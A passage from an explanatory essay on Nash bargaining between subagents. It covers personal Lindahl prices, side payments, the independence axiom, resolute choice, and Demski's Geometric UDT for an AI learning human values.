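The climber and the swimmer could also divide the week and spend 60 percent of it in the mountains. If each values all its days equally, dividing the week gives the same Nash product as the lottery. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a weakness of Nash bargaining. They describe a donor torn between a charity for poor people and one for animals. Many people in that position would rather split the money than toss a weighted coin and send it all to one charity. The Nash product can't explain this preference,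 because it depends only on how well each party expects to do on average.

### A compromise that neither will buy

If the options also include a lake in the hills, which both subagents value at 0.7, the utilities match an example by Greaves and Cotton-Barratt. They show that the Nash bargain picks the compromise, here the lake, if each party has between 30 and 70 percent of the bargaining power.

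| | Climber expects | Swimmer expects | Weighted sum | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountains | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Sea | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 60/40 lottery | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Lake | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The weighted sum and the Nash product are both highest for the lake, but subagents who buy probability for themselves don't choose it. The climber puts all 60 tokens on the mountains, because a token spent there is worth 0.01 to the climber and a token spent on the lake is worth 0.007. The swimmer bets on the sea for the same reason. They end up with the 60/40 lottery, although both would be better off at the lake.

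The cause is a free-rider problem. A token spent on the lake is worth 0.007 to each subagent, or 0.014 in total, but the subagent spending it counts only its own 0.007. If both moved one token to the lake, each would gain 0.004. But the climber is 0.003 better off keeping its own token on the mountains, whatever the swimmer does.

*The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem* (Fain, Goel and Munagala, 2016) describes the same trap in cities that let residents vote on how to spend part of the budget. In one example, half the residents value one project at 3/5, the other half value a second project at 3/5, and everyone values a third project at 2/5. If each resident directs an equal share of the money to their favorite project, the first two projects get half each and everyone's utility is 3/10. If all the money went to the third project, everyone's utility would be 2/5.

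The three rules also respond differently to the quality of the compromise:

| Value of the lake to each | Nash bargain | Weighted sum | Buying for oneself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 60% mountains, 40% sea | Mountains | 60% mountains, 40% sea |
| 0.55 | 89% lake, 11% mountains | Mountains | 60% mountains, 40% sea |
| 0.70 | Lake | Lake | 60% mountains, 40% sea |

The last column stays the same until the lake is as good as each subagent's favourite. So a market that allocates money well can be bad at choosing an action, even when its traders are honest and agree on the facts.

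### A separate price for each subagent

The economist Erik Lindahl's solution was to charge each person a different price for the same public good. Here are prices, in tokens per percentage point, that work for the holiday:

| | Mountains | Lake | Sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climber pays | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Swimmer pays | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |

The climber's 60 tokens can now buy 60 points of the mountains, worth 0.6, or 100 points of the lake, worth 0.7. The swimmer's 40 tokens can buy 40 points of the sea, worth 0.4, or 100 points of the lake, worth 0.7. Both order 100 points of the lake, and together they pay the 100 tokens it costs. Economists call this a Lindahl equilibrium. In it, everybody pays a different price and wants the same thing, as *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps* (2025) emphasises, whereas in an ordinary market everybody pays the same price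 and buys different amounts.

Fain and colleagues prove that if utilities are linear, as they are for lotteries, the Lindahl equilibrium is the option with the largest Nash product. Their voters have equal budgets, but the result carries over to unequal ones if each budget share becomes an exponent in the product. To see why, take each party's power times its value for an action, divided by the value it expects from the whole agreement, and add these terms up over the parties. At the Nash solution, the total is exactly 1 for every action that the agreement uses and at most 1 for the others. If an unused action had a total above 1, giving it a little probability would raise the product. At the lake, the totals are:

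Lake: 0.6 × 0.7 / 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.7 / 0.7 = 1

Mountains: 0.6 × 1 / 0.7 + 0 = 0.86

Sea: 0 + 0.4 × 1 / 0.7 = 0.57

The two terms for the lake, 0.6 and 0.4, are the personal prices.

Fain and colleagues want Lindahl equilibria because these lie in the core, which means that no group of voters could use its share of the budget to make all its members better off. The lake is in the core, since the climber alone could get only 0.6 and the swimmer only 0.4. The 60/40 lottery is outside the core because the climber and the swimmer would both do better by choosing the lake together.

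So a market can reproduce the Nash bargain over a shared action, but only with prices that depend on what each subagent wants. Setting those prices requires knowing what the subagents want, and they have reasons to lie about it. Suppose the climber claims to value the lake at only 0.31. The Nash bargain then gives 58 percent to the lake and 42 percent to the mountains. By their true values, the climber expects 0.83 instead of 0.70, and the swimmer expects 0.41. If the swimmer also claims to value the lake at 0.31, the lake drops out of the bargain and they return to the 60/40 lottery.

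Having many voters doesn't reliably fix this. Fain and colleagues give an example in which almost everybody is indifferent between two projects, so the two voters who care decide the result and still gain by lying. Their partly random procedure leaves voters almost nothing to gain by lying, but it needs far more voters than projects.

### What happens without an agreement

The match between personal prices and the Nash bargain also assumes that subagents who fail to agree get nothing. If they would fall back on the 60/40 lottery, the Nash bargain gives 88 percent to the lake and 12 percent to the mountains. The climber then expects 0.74 and the swimmer 0.61, because the lottery is worth more to the climber.

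Greaves and Cotton-Barratt concede that nothing settles the fallback for parts of one mind. Moral theories bargain only metaphorically, so there is no fact about what would happen if talks failed. One candidate gives each party the value of the available option it ranks worst, but this can give strange results. If the holiday example also includes a week in an airport hotel, which the climber values at −5 and the swimmer at 0, the climber's fallback drops to −5, even though neither would choose the hotel over the lake. The climber then gains a great deal from any agreement, which weakens its bargaining position, and the Nash bargain moves from the lake to the sea.

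They suggest leaving out options that are worse for everybody when working out the fallback. This restores the lake in our example, but it doesn't help us choose between the other candidates for the fallback, such as doing nothing or letting a randomly chosen party decide.

### Paying the other side

If the subagents can pay each other in something they both value, they may not need a lottery or a compromise. Suppose the climber and the swimmer would each pay 100 dollars for their favourite, and the lake isn't available. They can go to the mountains and have the climber pay the swimmer 40 dollars. The climber is then 60 dollars better off and the swimmer 40, which equals their expected gains from the lottery without the risk.

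Payments can also change where they go. Suppose the climber would pay 300 dollars for the mountains and 210 for the lake, while the swimmer still values the sea at 100 and the lake at 70. Without payments, the Nash bargain still picks the lake, because rescaling one party's values doesn't affect it. With payments, they choose the place with the highest total value in dollars. The mountains are worth 300 dollars to the two of them together and the lake is worth 280, so they go to the mountains and the climber pays the swimmer a share of the 300.

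| | Destination | Climber's gain | Swimmer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payments | Lake | $210 | $70 |
| Payments, no holiday if talks fail | Mountains | $180 | $120 |
| Payments, lake if talks fail | Mountains | $222 | $78 |

In the second row, the climber does worse than it did without payments. Under the bargain, the climber's enthusiasm counts as something the two produced together, and the swimmer gets 40 percent of it.

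*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, a forum post, makes the general case for such deals with a more extreme example. Alice and Bob must divide 100 tokens. Alice can exchange a token for a cent, and Bob can exchange it for ten million dollars. The plain Nash bargain gives them 50 tokens each, so Alice gets only 50 cents for her half. If payments are possible, Bob should take all the tokens, exchange them for a billion dollars and pay Alice half. The post points out that when both parties value money linearly and have enough of it, the Nash bargain with equal powers reduces to maximising the total surplus and splitting it equally.

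Commenters doubted that Alice deserves half, and the disagreement was again about the fallback. One objected that the split puts no value on Bob's exchange rate. Another thought that a self-interested Alice shouldn't expect more than a dollar, the most she could have got without payments. The post's defender answered that the billion dollars exists only if both agree, so their positions are symmetrical, although Bob should first recover anything he spent to get his exchange rate.

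The post also suggests that subagents could compensate each other by transferring weight, as the parties in Critch's theorem in effect do. This works poorly for a single choice, because maximizing a weighted sum changes the choice only when the weights cross a threshold. If the mountains and the sea are the only options, the climber could give the swimmer five points of its weight and they would still go to the mountains. If it gave eleven, they would go to the sea.

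### One decision at a time or all together

Subagents can also trade one decision for another, so the outcome depends on which decisions they bargain over together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Jenny, who is split evenly between two moral theories and faces two choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give a million dollars to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. The choice about the money matters more under the first theory, and the choice about killing matters more under the second.

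| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Donate to reduce extinction risk | 10 and −10 | 9 and 9 |
| Donate to homeless people | −9 and −9 | −10 and 10 |

If Jenny treats the choices separately, the Nash bargain is to toss a fair coin for each, which gives both theories an expected value of 0. If she treats them as one choice among four options, the bargain is to let two die and donate to reduce extinction risk. This gives each theory 9, because each gets its preferred option in the choice that has higher stakes according to that theory.

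Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this as a serious fault. Nobody can put every decision of a lifetime into one bargain, and any smaller grouping seems arbitrary. A weighted sum gives the same answer whether choices are grouped or taken one at a time, provided the theories agree that the choices are separate.

The person who chose between a two-dollar heads ticket and a one-dollar tails ticket before each of two fair tosses illustrates the same effect. If the four possible selves bargain over one toss at a time, they choose heads half the time. If three of them form a coalition across both tosses, they choose heads 75 percent of the time, which raises the person's expected winnings from $1.50 to $1.75. Always choosing heads would give expected winnings of $2.

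The figure of 75 percent depends on the selves bargaining in coalitions. If all four struck a single Nash bargain, with each getting no money if they failed to agree, they would choose heads 64 percent of the time. With ten tosses, a single bargain among all the selves would have them choose heads 99.7 percent of the time. Under either arrangement, they approach always choosing heads as the number of tosses grows.

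This follows from the condition behind the personal prices. Within one large bargain, each party's weight is its power divided by what it expects from the whole agreement, and each issue goes to the party with the larger weighted stake. The more issues the bargain covers, the less any one of them changes the weights. Settling one issue within a large enough Nash bargain is therefore much like maximizing the weighted sum in Harsanyi's theorem, although the bargain itself sets the weights.

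The ticket example assumes that each self cares about its total winnings. In *Local Memes Against Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant objects to a similar argument about an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible across a multiverse. He thinks caring about the total number already assumes the arithmetic answer, and somebody could care about paperclips geometrically instead. He suspects that people who believe they care about totals are often mistaken, because additive goals are easier to think about. So the convergence should persuade somebody who is sure they care about their total winnings, but it gives no reason to care about the total in the first place.

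### When beliefs differ too

The climber and the swimmer agreed on the facts, but when subagents differ in both beliefs and values, using a single set of group probabilities can lead the group to reject a deal that every member wants. In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) proves that, given some mild further conditions, a group that maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule must combine its members' values by a weighted sum and their beliefs by a weighted geometric average.

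In the cake example, Alice and Bob were equally confident in different colours, so with equal weights the geometric average of their beliefs is 50 percent for each colour. Splitting the cake gives a total utility of 40 and giving it all to one person gives 30, so Dietrich's group always splits it, and Alice and Bob get 20 each. Both would prefer to let the colour determine who gets the whole cake, since each would then expect a utility of 27.

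Critch's rule makes that bet by letting the weights follow the evidence, so the group's values change as it learns. Dietrich's group has one stable set of values, but it turns down deals that its members want because their beliefs differ. If Alice and Bob could bet money on the cake's colour and split the cake, they could have both the bet and stable group values.

### Counting the subagents

If the agent followed the subagent with the most tokens, its choice would depend on how we counted the subagents. The climber has 60 percent, so the agent would follow the climber. If we described the climber as two subagents with 30 percent each, the swimmer would have the largest share and they would all go to the sea. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise this as a problem for acting on whichever moral theory one finds most likely.

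The Nash product avoids this problem as long as the powers come from something that divides when the subagent does, such as a budget or a degree of confidence. Dividing the tails-self in two left the Kelly bet unchanged for the same reason.

The protection covers only exact copies. Suppose the climber is two subagents, each with 30 percent of the power, who both value the mountains at 1 and the sea at 0. One values the lake at 1 and the other at 0.4, so their average is still 0.7. If we treat them as one climber, the Nash bargain picks the lake. If we treat them separately, it gives the lake 95 percent and the mountains 5 percent, because the second climber loses more by going to the lake than the average climber does. In the coin market, we could merge A and B into Marge at fixed odds without changing any bets, even though their beliefs were far apart. But when subagents with different values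 share one action, merging them can change what the agent does.

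## Agreeing once or bargaining again after each observation

Critch's theorem describes how influence moves between subagents but does not determine their starting weights. A Nash bargain can set those weights if the subagents bargain over whole policies, which specify what to do after every possible observation. If they bargain again after each observation, the weights no longer follow Bayes' rule.

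### Where the starting weights come from

Suppose two parties agree on the policy with the largest Nash product. Write α for a party's bargaining power and G for its gain, which is the utility it expects from the agreed policy, by its own beliefs, minus what it would get without an agreement. Giving some other policy a tiny probability can't raise the product, so, as with the personal prices for the holiday, the agreed policy must also maximise

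(α₁/G₁) × E₁[U₁] + (α₂/G₂) × E₂[U₂]

This is the weighted sum in Critch's proof. A party's starting weight is therefore proportional to its bargaining power divided by its gain, and by Critch's theorem each observation then multiplies it by the probability the party gave to that observation:

weight ∝ (bargaining power / gain) × probability given to the observations so far

The first factor comes from Nash's rule and the second from Bayes' rule.

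In the cake example, a whole cake is worth 30 to Alice or Bob and half is worth 20. If they get no cake without an agreement, the product of their expected gains from always splitting it is 20 × 20 = 400. Giving it to whoever predicted its colour raises the product to 27 × 27 = 729, the largest possible. Their gains are equal, so they get the equal starting weights assumed earlier. Seeing a red cake changes those weights to 0.9 and 0.1.

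A and B's evening, with the same utilities of 30, 20 and 0, is less symmetrical. If they get nothing without an agreement, the product of their gains is largest when they follow A's plan after heads and, after tails, choose the compromise with probability 3/8 and B's plan with probability 5/8. A then expects 21 and B expects 23.6. Dividing their equal bargaining powers by these gains gives A a starting weight of 9/17, the same weight that earlier allowed a second coin to decide after tails.

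If A and B would fall back on the compromise instead, A's starting weight is still 9/17. The only change is that after tails they now pick the compromise with probability 51 percent. A then expects 22.1 and B 22.4. Critch warns that a party can gain by overstating what it could get alone. If A claimed its fallback was worth 21 instead of 20, A would expect 22.6 and B only 21.8.

### A second bargain cancels the bet

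Suppose the robot sees a red cake and Alice and Bob bargain again, with equal bargaining power and no cake if they fail to agree. Their earlier predictions no longer matter, since both know what each option would give them. Splitting the cake gives a Nash product of 20 × 20 = 400, compared with zero for giving it all to Alice and 15 × 15 = 225 for a fair toss for the whole cake, so they split it. They would also split a green cake, so before the robot looks, each expects 20 instead of 27.

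Updating the bargaining powers by Bayes' rule would not restore the bet. After red, Alice would have a power of 0.9 and Bob 0.1. The Nash bargain would then give Alice the whole cake with a probability of 70 percent and split it otherwise, so Bob would still get something.

| When they bargain | If the cake is red | If the cake is green | Each expects beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, before the robot looks | Alice gets it | Bob gets it | 27 |
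| Afterwards, with powers of 0.9 and 0.1 | 70% Alice, 30% split | 70% Bob, 30% split | 24.9 |
| Afterwards, with equal powers | Split | Split | 20 |

A Nash bargain gives something to every party with any bargaining power, as long as there is something to share. The original plan gives Bob nothing after red, so a new bargain can reproduce it only if Bob's power falls to zero. Maximizing the weighted sum gives Bob no cake even though his weight is positive, because 0.1 is too small.

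In the coin market, bargaining again need not change how the money is divided. After heads, A has 171.43 dollars and B has 28.57. If they bargain again over the 200 dollars, with powers of 6/7 and 1/7 and no money for either if they fail to agree, they divide it the same way. The market already treated A after heads and B after heads as separate parties, so the second bargain only repeats part of the first. But if they bargain with equal powers, each gets 100 dollars and the price returns to 35 cents. If they did this after every toss, the group would never learn anything about the coin.

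A second bargain also requires cancelling the first. After a red cake, Bob wants to renegotiate and Alice doesn't. If the original plan stands until both agree to change it, the plan becomes the new disagreement point. Any change would leave Alice worse off, so the plan stays in place. Critch's parties are protected from renegotiation because they choose a machine's policy before switching it on. Subagents within a person have no obvious equivalent, and the subagent that lost the bet will often still be there to object.

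### When everyone agrees on the odds

Alice and Bob bet because they disagreed about a colour, but timing also matters when the parties have the same beliefs. Gustafsson (2022), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, shows this for one version of prioritarianism, the ethical view that a benefit matters more if it goes to somebody worse off. This "ex-ante" version works out each person's expected well-being, applies a function that rises more slowly as well-being increases, and adds up the results. If the function is the logarithm, the sum is the logarithm of a Nash product with equal powers and a fallback of zero.

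Here is his example with invented numbers and the logarithm. Somebody tosses a fair coin, and a choice follows:

| | Equal option | Unequal option |
|---|---|---|
| After heads | Alice 20, Bob 20 | Alice 30, Bob 12 |
| After tails | Alice 20, Bob 20 | Alice 12, Bob 30 |

After the toss, the product is 400 for the equal option and 360 for the unequal one, so the theory requires the equal option whichever way the toss comes out. Before the toss, a plan to take the unequal option in either case gives Alice and Bob an expected 21 each, against 20 for the equal option. Anyone who applies the theory at each step therefore follows a plan that everybody expects, before the toss, to be worse. Gustafsson proves that such a case exists for every function of this kind.

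One reply is that the better plan was never available, because whoever has to choose after the toss will abandon it. Gustafsson answers that they would abandon it only because they follow the theory we are assessing.

A prioritarian can instead stick to the plan that looked best before the toss. Gustafsson asks why that moment should be special. If we count from each person's first decision, the problem returns when Alice makes the choice after heads, Bob makes the choice after tails, and neither has decided anything before. If we count from the beginning of time, we need to know the expected well-being of people who might never have existed. Sticking to the plan also means giving Alice 10 more and Bob 8 less after heads, even though Bob ends up worse off and a prioritarian is supposed to care most about the person who is worse off.

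Subagents who once made an explicit agreement have a natural starting point, but most parts of a mind never made such an agreement. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt faced a similar difficulty when they asked which of a person's decisions should go into a single bargain.

### The married couple

Garrabrant thinks the earlier agreement should hold, and he argues for it with the example of a married couple. Alice wants to live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston. Bob's preference is strong enough that, with only two options, they would choose Boston. But Bob may get a job in California, which he would much prefer to either city. Alice likes California about as much as Boston. They think there is an 80 percent chance of an offer, and they have to decide where to live if it doesn't come.

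Garrabrant gives no utilities, but these fit his story:

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob | 1 | 4 | 10 |

Without California, the products are 3 for Atlanta and 8 for Boston. With an 80 percent chance of California, falling back on Atlanta gives Alice 2.2 and Bob 8.2, a product of 18.04, while falling back on Boston gives them 2 and 8.8, a product of 17.6. So the couple prefers Boston to Atlanta, but prefers "California if possible, otherwise Atlanta" to "California if possible, otherwise Boston". Adding the same chance of California to both options reverses their preference, which violates the independence axiom.

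The formula for starting weights explains the reversal. If the couple can choose only Boston or Atlanta, they choose Boston, and Bob's gain of 4 gives him a third of the total weight. The prospect of California raises his gain to 8.2 and cuts his weight to about a fifth. Bob cares three times as much as Alice about the choice between Boston and Atlanta, so Boston wins only if he has more than a quarter of the weight. The couple violates the axiom because the available options determine the weights. Once the weights are fixed, they rank everything by a weighted sum and obey the axiom.

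The usual objection is that somebody could exploit them. Suppose they hold the plan that falls back on Boston, and a trader charges them a penny to swap it for the plan that falls back on Atlanta. When the offer doesn't come, the trader charges another penny to let them move to Boston after all. They have paid two pennies to end up with the plan they started with.

Garrabrant replies that they would refuse the second trade. Bob did very well in the worlds where the offer came, and the couple takes those worlds into account even after learning that they aren't in one of them. He calls this being updateless. He then supposes that the couple had already settled on California when the offer was withdrawn, and had never discussed what they would do without it. They could still ask what they would have agreed to if they had thought about it earlier, and move to Atlanta. Garrabrant thinks it makes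 sense for one person to treat different kinds of preferences in this way.

### Must a sensible couple obey the axiom?

A forum post from March 2026, *On The Independence Axiom*, defends this kind of reply in general. It starts from a 1988 theorem by the economist Peter Hammond, which derives independence from the assumptions that agents carry out their plans and that, at each choice, they consider only what is still possible. An agent who drops the second assumption can violate independence and still carry out every plan, so the trader has nothing to exploit.

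The post calls this policy resolute choice, a term from the philosopher Edward McClennen. It contrasts resolute choice with sophisticated choice, in which agents predict what they will want later and plan around it. A sophisticated couple knows it would end up choosing Boston, so it never plans on Atlanta.

| How the couple handles the later choice | Without an offer, they move to | Alice expects | Bob expects | Product |
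|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to its plan | Atlanta | 2.2 | 8.2 | 18.04 |
| Predicts that it would switch | Boston | 2.0 | 8.8 | 17.60 |
| Plans on Atlanta, then switches | Boston, less two pennies | Just under 2.0 | Just under 8.8 | Just under 17.60 |

The post originally claimed that sophisticated choice also protects agents from exploitation. A commenter pointed out that such agents can still pay for something they could have kept for free, and the author accepted the correction. For example, the sophisticated couple would pay somebody to make Boston unavailable later, although it could get the same result for free by keeping its word.

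The commenter also raised a dilemma for resolute choice, which he credited to Gustafsson. When the time comes to move to Atlanta, the couple either prefers Boston or doesn't. If it does, moving goes against its own preferences. If it doesn't, its preferences have changed, which does not defend its earlier ones. The post's author answered that a resolute agent's preferences were always about the whole course of events, so they never change. That answer works for Garrabrant's couple, but it implies that two couples with the same tastes, deciding between the same two cities, can rightly choose differently because one of them nearly moved to California.

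Some critics think the couple can have what it wants without giving up the independence axiom. One of Garrabrant's commenters suggested including the job offer in the description of the outcome. The couple can then give Atlanta with an offer and Atlanta without one different utilities. For example, it could adopt Bob's wishes if the offer comes and Alice's if it doesn't. It would then choose California with an offer and Atlanta without one, and still obey independence.

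But the new utilities depend on the odds. If the chance of an offer were 10 percent instead of 80, the couple would fall back on Boston, so it would need different utilities for the same outcomes. The commenter thought Garrabrant's couple confused beliefs with values, since what it wants depends on its own probabilities. Under his repair, what the couple wants still depends on its probabilities, but only when it chooses its utility function.

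*On The Independence Axiom* objects more broadly that describing outcomes in enough detail can excuse any behaviour. Its main example is the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices that violates independence. Most people prefer a certain million euros to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of one million, a 10 percent chance of five million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Yet most also prefer a 10 percent chance of five million to an 11 percent chance of one million. Removing an 89 percent chance of a million from both options in the first pair gives the second pair.

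The standard defence is that getting nothing hurts more if you have just turned down a certain million, so it is a different outcome. One commenter proposed testing this by giving the money to a charity and never telling the chooser the result. Someone replied that they would still make the usual choices, because their charity was short of money and the certain million mattered. They switched to the risky option when the prize was ten dollars for a friend. This is one person's introspection, but it suggests that disappointment isn't the whole explanation, at least for large amounts.

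Another critic of Garrabrant recommended insurance, with Bob promising to compensate Alice if the offer doesn't come and they move to Boston. Suppose, with the utilities above, that Bob can transfer utility to Alice one for one. If they move to Boston and he transfers 2, Alice ends up with 4 and Bob with 2. Both do better than in Atlanta, where they would get 3 and 1. Garrabrant agreed that a couple who can make such transfers should maximise the sum of their utilities and then compensate each other. He had used the example of deciding where to spend the rest of their lives because he thought no payment could easily make up for it.

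### Kelly betting keeps the axiom

Kelly betting doesn't have this problem, because a Kelly bettor maximises the expected logarithm of wealth and can therefore satisfy the axioms. When a reader asked Garrabrant how Kelly betting fitted his definition of geometric rationality, he said that the definition was mainly about Nash bargaining.

As with the two bargains over the coin, the difference is whether the logarithm comes before or after averaging. A Kelly bettor takes it before, so adding an 80 percent chance of the same third outcome to two bets adds the same amount to both averages and can't change which is larger. The couple takes logarithms after averaging, when the chance of California has already added 1.6 to Alice's expected utility and 8 to Bob's. The utility still to be decided is then a large part of Alice's total and a small part of Bob's, so her wishes count for more.

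*On The Independence Axiom* nonetheless presents Peters's growth-rate approach, which leads to Kelly betting, as a justified violation of independence. The approach uses the logarithm when gains compound and plain money when they add up, so the function being maximised changes with the situation. Commenters objected that someone who always maximises the expected logarithm of final wealth would also take more risk when many small bets add up, and would never violate independence. The author replied that the two differ, because on his account someone facing additive bets should ignore risk entirely. They agree about compounding bets, for which the growth-rate rule and expected log wealth recommend the same stakes.

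### Bargaining between hypotheses

In November 2025, Demski proposed a way to combine learning from evidence with a single agreement made in advance. He calls it Geometric UDT, after Garrabrant's geometric rationality and updateless decision theory. Under updateless decision theory, an agent chooses the policy that looks best from its starting beliefs and never revises those beliefs. Demski was asking how a highly capable AI could learn what humans value if it never updates.

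In his example, humans value either puppies or rainbows, and the AI gives each hypothesis a probability of 50 percent. It will find out within seconds which is true. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. An updateless agent would choose the best policy, which is to find out and then make whichever humans value, for an expected value of 95.

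The trouble starts with hypotheses that Demski calls "nosy neighbors". These care about what happens in every possible world, including worlds in which humans value something else. Suppose they care about both worlds equally:

| Policy | Value if humans value rainbows | Value if humans value puppies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
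| Make what humans value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

The updateless agent now always makes rainbows, even after seeing conclusive evidence that humans want puppies.

Demski's solution treats the hypotheses as parties to a Nash bargain. The disagreement point is the policy of an ordinary agent that updates on evidence, which here is the last row. The AI chooses the policy with the largest product of gains over that point. In this example no other policy is better for both hypotheses, so the AI makes what humans value. It would depart from the last row only for a trade that benefits both hypotheses. For instance, if rainbows were twice as easy to make in the puppy world and puppies twice as easy in the rainbow world, both hypotheses would gain if the AI made rainbows in the puppy world and puppies in the rainbow world.

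The bargain sets the weights for the agreement, while Bayes' rule shapes the fallback, because an updating agent gives more control to a hypothesis as it becomes more probable. Demski notes that the agreed policy is Pareto optimal, so it maximises expected utility for some prior, but that this "fair" prior may differ from the AI's honest one. In the example, the last row is among the best policies only if the prior gives rainbows 47 percent and puppies 53, since 0.47 × 100 roughly equals 0.53 × 90. The honest prior of 50 percent each always favours rainbows. Demski also considers using the hypotheses' probabilities as exponents in the product, so that the result depends less on how one divides the hypotheses.

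The same method preserves the bet on the cake. If the fallback is the bargain that Alice and Bob would strike after seeing the colour, each gets 20 without an agreement beforehand. Giving the cake to whoever predicted the colour gives each of them 7 more than that, and no other policy has a larger product of gains.

One commenter saw no problem with always making rainbows. The commenter argued that if both hypotheses care equally about every world, there is no point in finding out which is true, so the AI should make whichever takes fewer resources. Demski agreed that this would be right if people cared half about rainbows and half about puppies. But he was imagining people with one definite set of values that they can't yet describe, and for them the bargain avoids the risk of losing everything. The choice between averaging and bargaining therefore depends on whether the 50 percent is how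 much people care about each thing or the probability that each hypothesis describes their values.

Demski also concedes that Geometric UDT fails if two hypotheses have exactly opposite preferences. Any gain for one is a loss for the other, so their two factors in the product can never both be positive. The rule then ranks the fallback equal to a policy that helps every other hypothesis and leaves these two as they were. He suggests requiring agreement only from a large enough coalition of hypotheses, but he hasn't worked out which coalitions would count.

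### Promises that outlive a merger

Richard Ngo, who co-wrote the work on logarithmic pools, argued in 2025 that agreeing once is too much to expect of the parties. Suppose Alice and Bob both value cake linearly and merge into a single agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, as Harsanyi's theorem requires. Whoever has the larger weight gets all the cake. If the weights are equal, the agent is indifferent to who gets it, so the slightest consideration can give all of it to either of them. Alice and Bob might want the merged agent to value fairness, but a weighted sum of their utilities can't include that value.

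Two agents that plan to merge could toss a coin to decide whose utility function the new agent will have. Ngo objects that the loser would then have every reason to break the agreement. In a similar case from a forum user, one AI wants at least 60 percent of the universe turned into paperclips and another wants 60 percent turned into staples. A merged agent that adds up their utilities will pursue whichever goal is more likely to succeed, even if the odds are 51 to 49, so the AI with the less likely goal would refuse to merge. Another user answered that the AIs could toss a coin before the merger and build an agent with the winner's goal. This works if both trust the coin and neither can back out.

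A commenter defended the weighted sum against Ngo, arguing that if an agent weights two parties equally and gives cake to whichever is cheaper to supply, both can expect to do better than if it split the budget. Suppose a day's budget buys ten cakes for one party or eight for the other, and each is equally likely to be the cheaper one. Spending everything on the cheaper party gives each an expected five cakes a day, while splitting the budget equally gives each 4.5. Ngo accepted the arithmetic but replied that the approach breaks down once the bargaining is even slightly less ideal.

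He therefore suggests that the parties bargain over procedures for making decisions instead of over outcomes. Nobody can list every situation in advance, but a rule such as "I cut, you choose" still works in cases that neither party foresaw, and each has a reason to follow it honestly, though it may be less efficient. Another commenter insisted that two agents who merge should want a Pareto optimal result, which means maximising some weighted sum of their utilities. Ngo answered that a married couple would never act inconsistently if one spouse made all the decisions, taking the other's wishes into account. But few people would trust a spouse with that much power, because nothing would make the spouse keep considering their wishes. Most couples would rather each keep some control, even if their decisions sometimes clash.
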